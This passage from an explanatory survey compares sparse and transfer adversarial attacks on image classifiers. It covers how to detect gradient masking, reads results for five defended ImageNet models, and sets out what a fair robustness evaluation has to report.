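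Zhong and Liu call this gradient masking and describe it as common among sparse attacks. Sparse-RS also beat projected Sparse-PGD on the four networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, but only by 0.6 to 3.2 points, and Sparse-PGD won by about 7 points on the networks trained against ℓ1 attacks. Sparse-RS's lead is far larger on the networks trained on sparse attacks, so that training probably changed them in a way that makes gradient attacks fail.

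An attack can fail because the network's gradients are misleading or because the attack uses them poorly, and a better attack could fix the second problem. The retest in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* suggests that both problems occur. On networks trained against Sparse-PGD, gradients poorly predicted the effect of adding a pixel, but they were still useful, since GRS, which also uses gradients, found adversarial examples that Sparse-AutoAttack had missed.

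In practice, a tester can look for masking in several ways:

- Run an attack that uses no gradients. If it succeeds where a gradient attack with a similar budget failed, the gradient attack was inadequate.
- Raise the limit until the attack can change every pixel to any colour. It could then replace the whole picture, so robust accuracy should fall to about zero. If it levels off well above that, the attack isn't working.
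- Add steps and restarts. If accuracy keeps falling, the earlier figure was too high.
- Attack another model and transfer the images. If they fool the defended model more often than a direct white-box attack does, the white-box attack has missed perturbations that exist.

These checks can show that an attack failed, but passing all of them doesn't prove that the model is robust. Query attacks can also miss many adversarial examples. Zhong and Liu also trained a network with PGD0 on photographs of traffic signs and let the attacks change 600 of each image's 50,176 pixels. Sparse-RS, a query attack that uses random search, left the network with 37.6% accuracy, while both versions of Sparse-PGD, which uses the gradient, left it with 0%. Larger images give a random search many more pixels to try, which may explain why the gradient was so much more useful.

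This is a reason for caution about defences tested with only one type of sparse attack. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) changes the first layer of the network. An ordinary unit in that layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. The modified unit discards the k largest and k smallest products before adding up the rest.

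Suppose the products are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, which sum to 0.5. With k = 1, the unit drops 0.4 and −0.2, leaving 0.3. If an attacker changes the last input to make its product −50, the ordinary sum falls to −49.3 but the truncated sum stays at 0.3. The protection is only partial, because changing the 0.4 to −50 instead would make the unit drop 0.3 and −50, leaving −0.2. But however large the change, the other products limit how far a single input can move the result.

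Beliaev and colleagues combined this with adversarial training and reported much better robustness than with adversarial training alone. They used Sparse-RS both to generate training images and to measure robust accuracy. A gradient-free attack makes sense here because the products the unit discards contribute no gradient, which could easily mislead a white-box attack. But testing with the attack used in training also made PGD0-T look robust, so this defence needs testing against a different strong attack, such as Sparse-PGD or GRS.

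### Five defences against transferred images

The transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes five defended ImageNet models. One is adversarially trained. Another uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common label. The other three clean the picture before classifying it. HGD and NRP use trained networks to remove the perturbation, and DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model.

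The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent, with the same surrogate and limit as in the benchmark's tests on undefended models.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.0 | 26.8 | 8.8 | 53.1 | 15.8 |
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 27.4 | 17.9 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| VMI-FGSM | 41.9 | 30.5 | 47.5 | 61.3 | 22.9 |
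| LTP | 41.1 | 29.4 | 97.3 | 69.8 | 26.0 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 85.7 | 93.2 | 86.4 | 75.3 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 69.4 | 98.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

The success rates of about 40% against the adversarially trained network are probably mostly errors it would make without an attack. The benchmark counts such errors as successes, and Wang and colleagues don't report the network's accuracy on clean images. I-FGSM and LTP had nearly the same success against this network, at 39.7% and 41.1%, although they averaged 19.6% and 87.5% against the undefended victims. The lowest rate against this network for any untargeted attack in the benchmark was 38.4%. This pattern is consistent with the network mislabeling around 38% of clean images and most of the attacks adding very few errors.

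The targeted results support this, since an ordinary error rarely produces the label the attacker wants. Every targeted attack except OPS succeeded on at most 0.3% of images on this network. OPS succeeded on 45.2%, more than twice its 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. A defended network is unlikely to be so much easier to steer towards a chosen label, so the 45.2% figure needs checking.

If the network does mislabel 38% of clean pictures, and those pictures stay wrong under attack, the success rate on the remaining 62% is:

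(reported rate − 38) / 62

This gives about 3% for FGSM and I-FGSM, 4% for MI-FGSM, 37% for OPS and 53% for DRA. The 38% is only an estimate, but it shows how much the reported rates can overstate the success of weak attacks. For the same reason, the similar results of FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM on this network provide almost no evidence of which transfers best.

HGD shows most clearly why failed transfer should not be treated as robustness. I-FGSM fooled it on 5.9% of images, the lowest rate for any of the five defences, but OPS fooled it on 98.1%, the highest. The adversarially trained network had the second highest rate under I-FGSM and the lowest under OPS.

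A transfer test tries one perturbation per image, fitted to another model. If it fails, many other perturbations within the limit may still succeed, so even OPS and DRA give only upper bounds on robust accuracy. The benchmark didn't test an attacker with access to HGD, who could compute gradients through both the denoiser and the classifier.

The best attack also depends on the defence. OPS had a higher average success rate than DRA on the undefended models (96.5% compared with 88.2%), but DRA did better against adversarial training and randomised smoothing. Similarly, TIM, which smooths the gradient, averaged only 31.1% on the undefended models, compared with 50.9% for DIM, but against DiffPure TIM succeeded on 32.3% of images and DIM on 19.9%. Testing only the attack that does best on undefended models can therefore underestimate the risk to a defended one.

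### What a fair comparison has to report

Robust accuracy means little without the attack's limit and its unit. For a sparse attack, readers need to know whether the limit counts pixels or colour entries, whether it applies to every image or only on average, and how much each colour value can change. The limit on colour changes can determine whether a defence appears to work. Beliaev and colleagues found that earlier sparse defences were no longer robust once the attack could change the selected inputs by larger amounts. Results at several limits are more useful than a result at one, as the two PORT networks show.

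Every robust accuracy or attack success rate should appear beside the model's clean accuracy, with a statement of whether images misclassified before the attack count as successes. Including an undefended network with a similar architecture also helps. *VanillaBench* points out that RobustBench lists only defended models, so its leaderboard doesn't show how much each defence reduced clean accuracy.

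A fair comparison requires tuning each attack with comparable effort and running it with suitable settings. Zhong and Liu tuned Sparse-RS until it beat its original version and raised PGD0 from its default 20 steps to 300, which makes their comparison with those attacks more convincing. SparseFool has no pixel limit, so they cut its finished perturbations down to 20 pixels, which they acknowledge weakens it drastically. The 49.4% accuracy that the DM network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept under SparseFool is therefore a poor measure of the attack. For a minimum-size attack like SparseFool, it would be fairer to count the images on which it succeeds within 20 pixels without truncation.

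Sample size matters when the differences are small. Zhong and Liu used only 500 images for their ImageNet-100 and traffic-sign tests, and CornerSearch ran on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images because it requires so much computation. At a robust accuracy of 60%, the margin of sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way with 500 images, and about 1 point with the 10,000 images of the full CIFAR-10 test set.

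The surrogate matters as much as the method in transfer attacks. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks mainly within a category, such as input transformations, because attackers can combine methods from different categories and comparing across them may mislead. This is sensible for judging a new transformation, but a comparison with PGD has to cross categories, so it should also report the access each attack had and the number of passes or queries it used.

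It also helps to publish which images each attack fooled along with the totals. Suppose two attacks each leave 60% robust accuracy. The combined figure is still 60% if they fooled the same images, but 20% if they fooled entirely different ones. With results for each image, later researchers can add a new attack to the table without rerunning the old ones.
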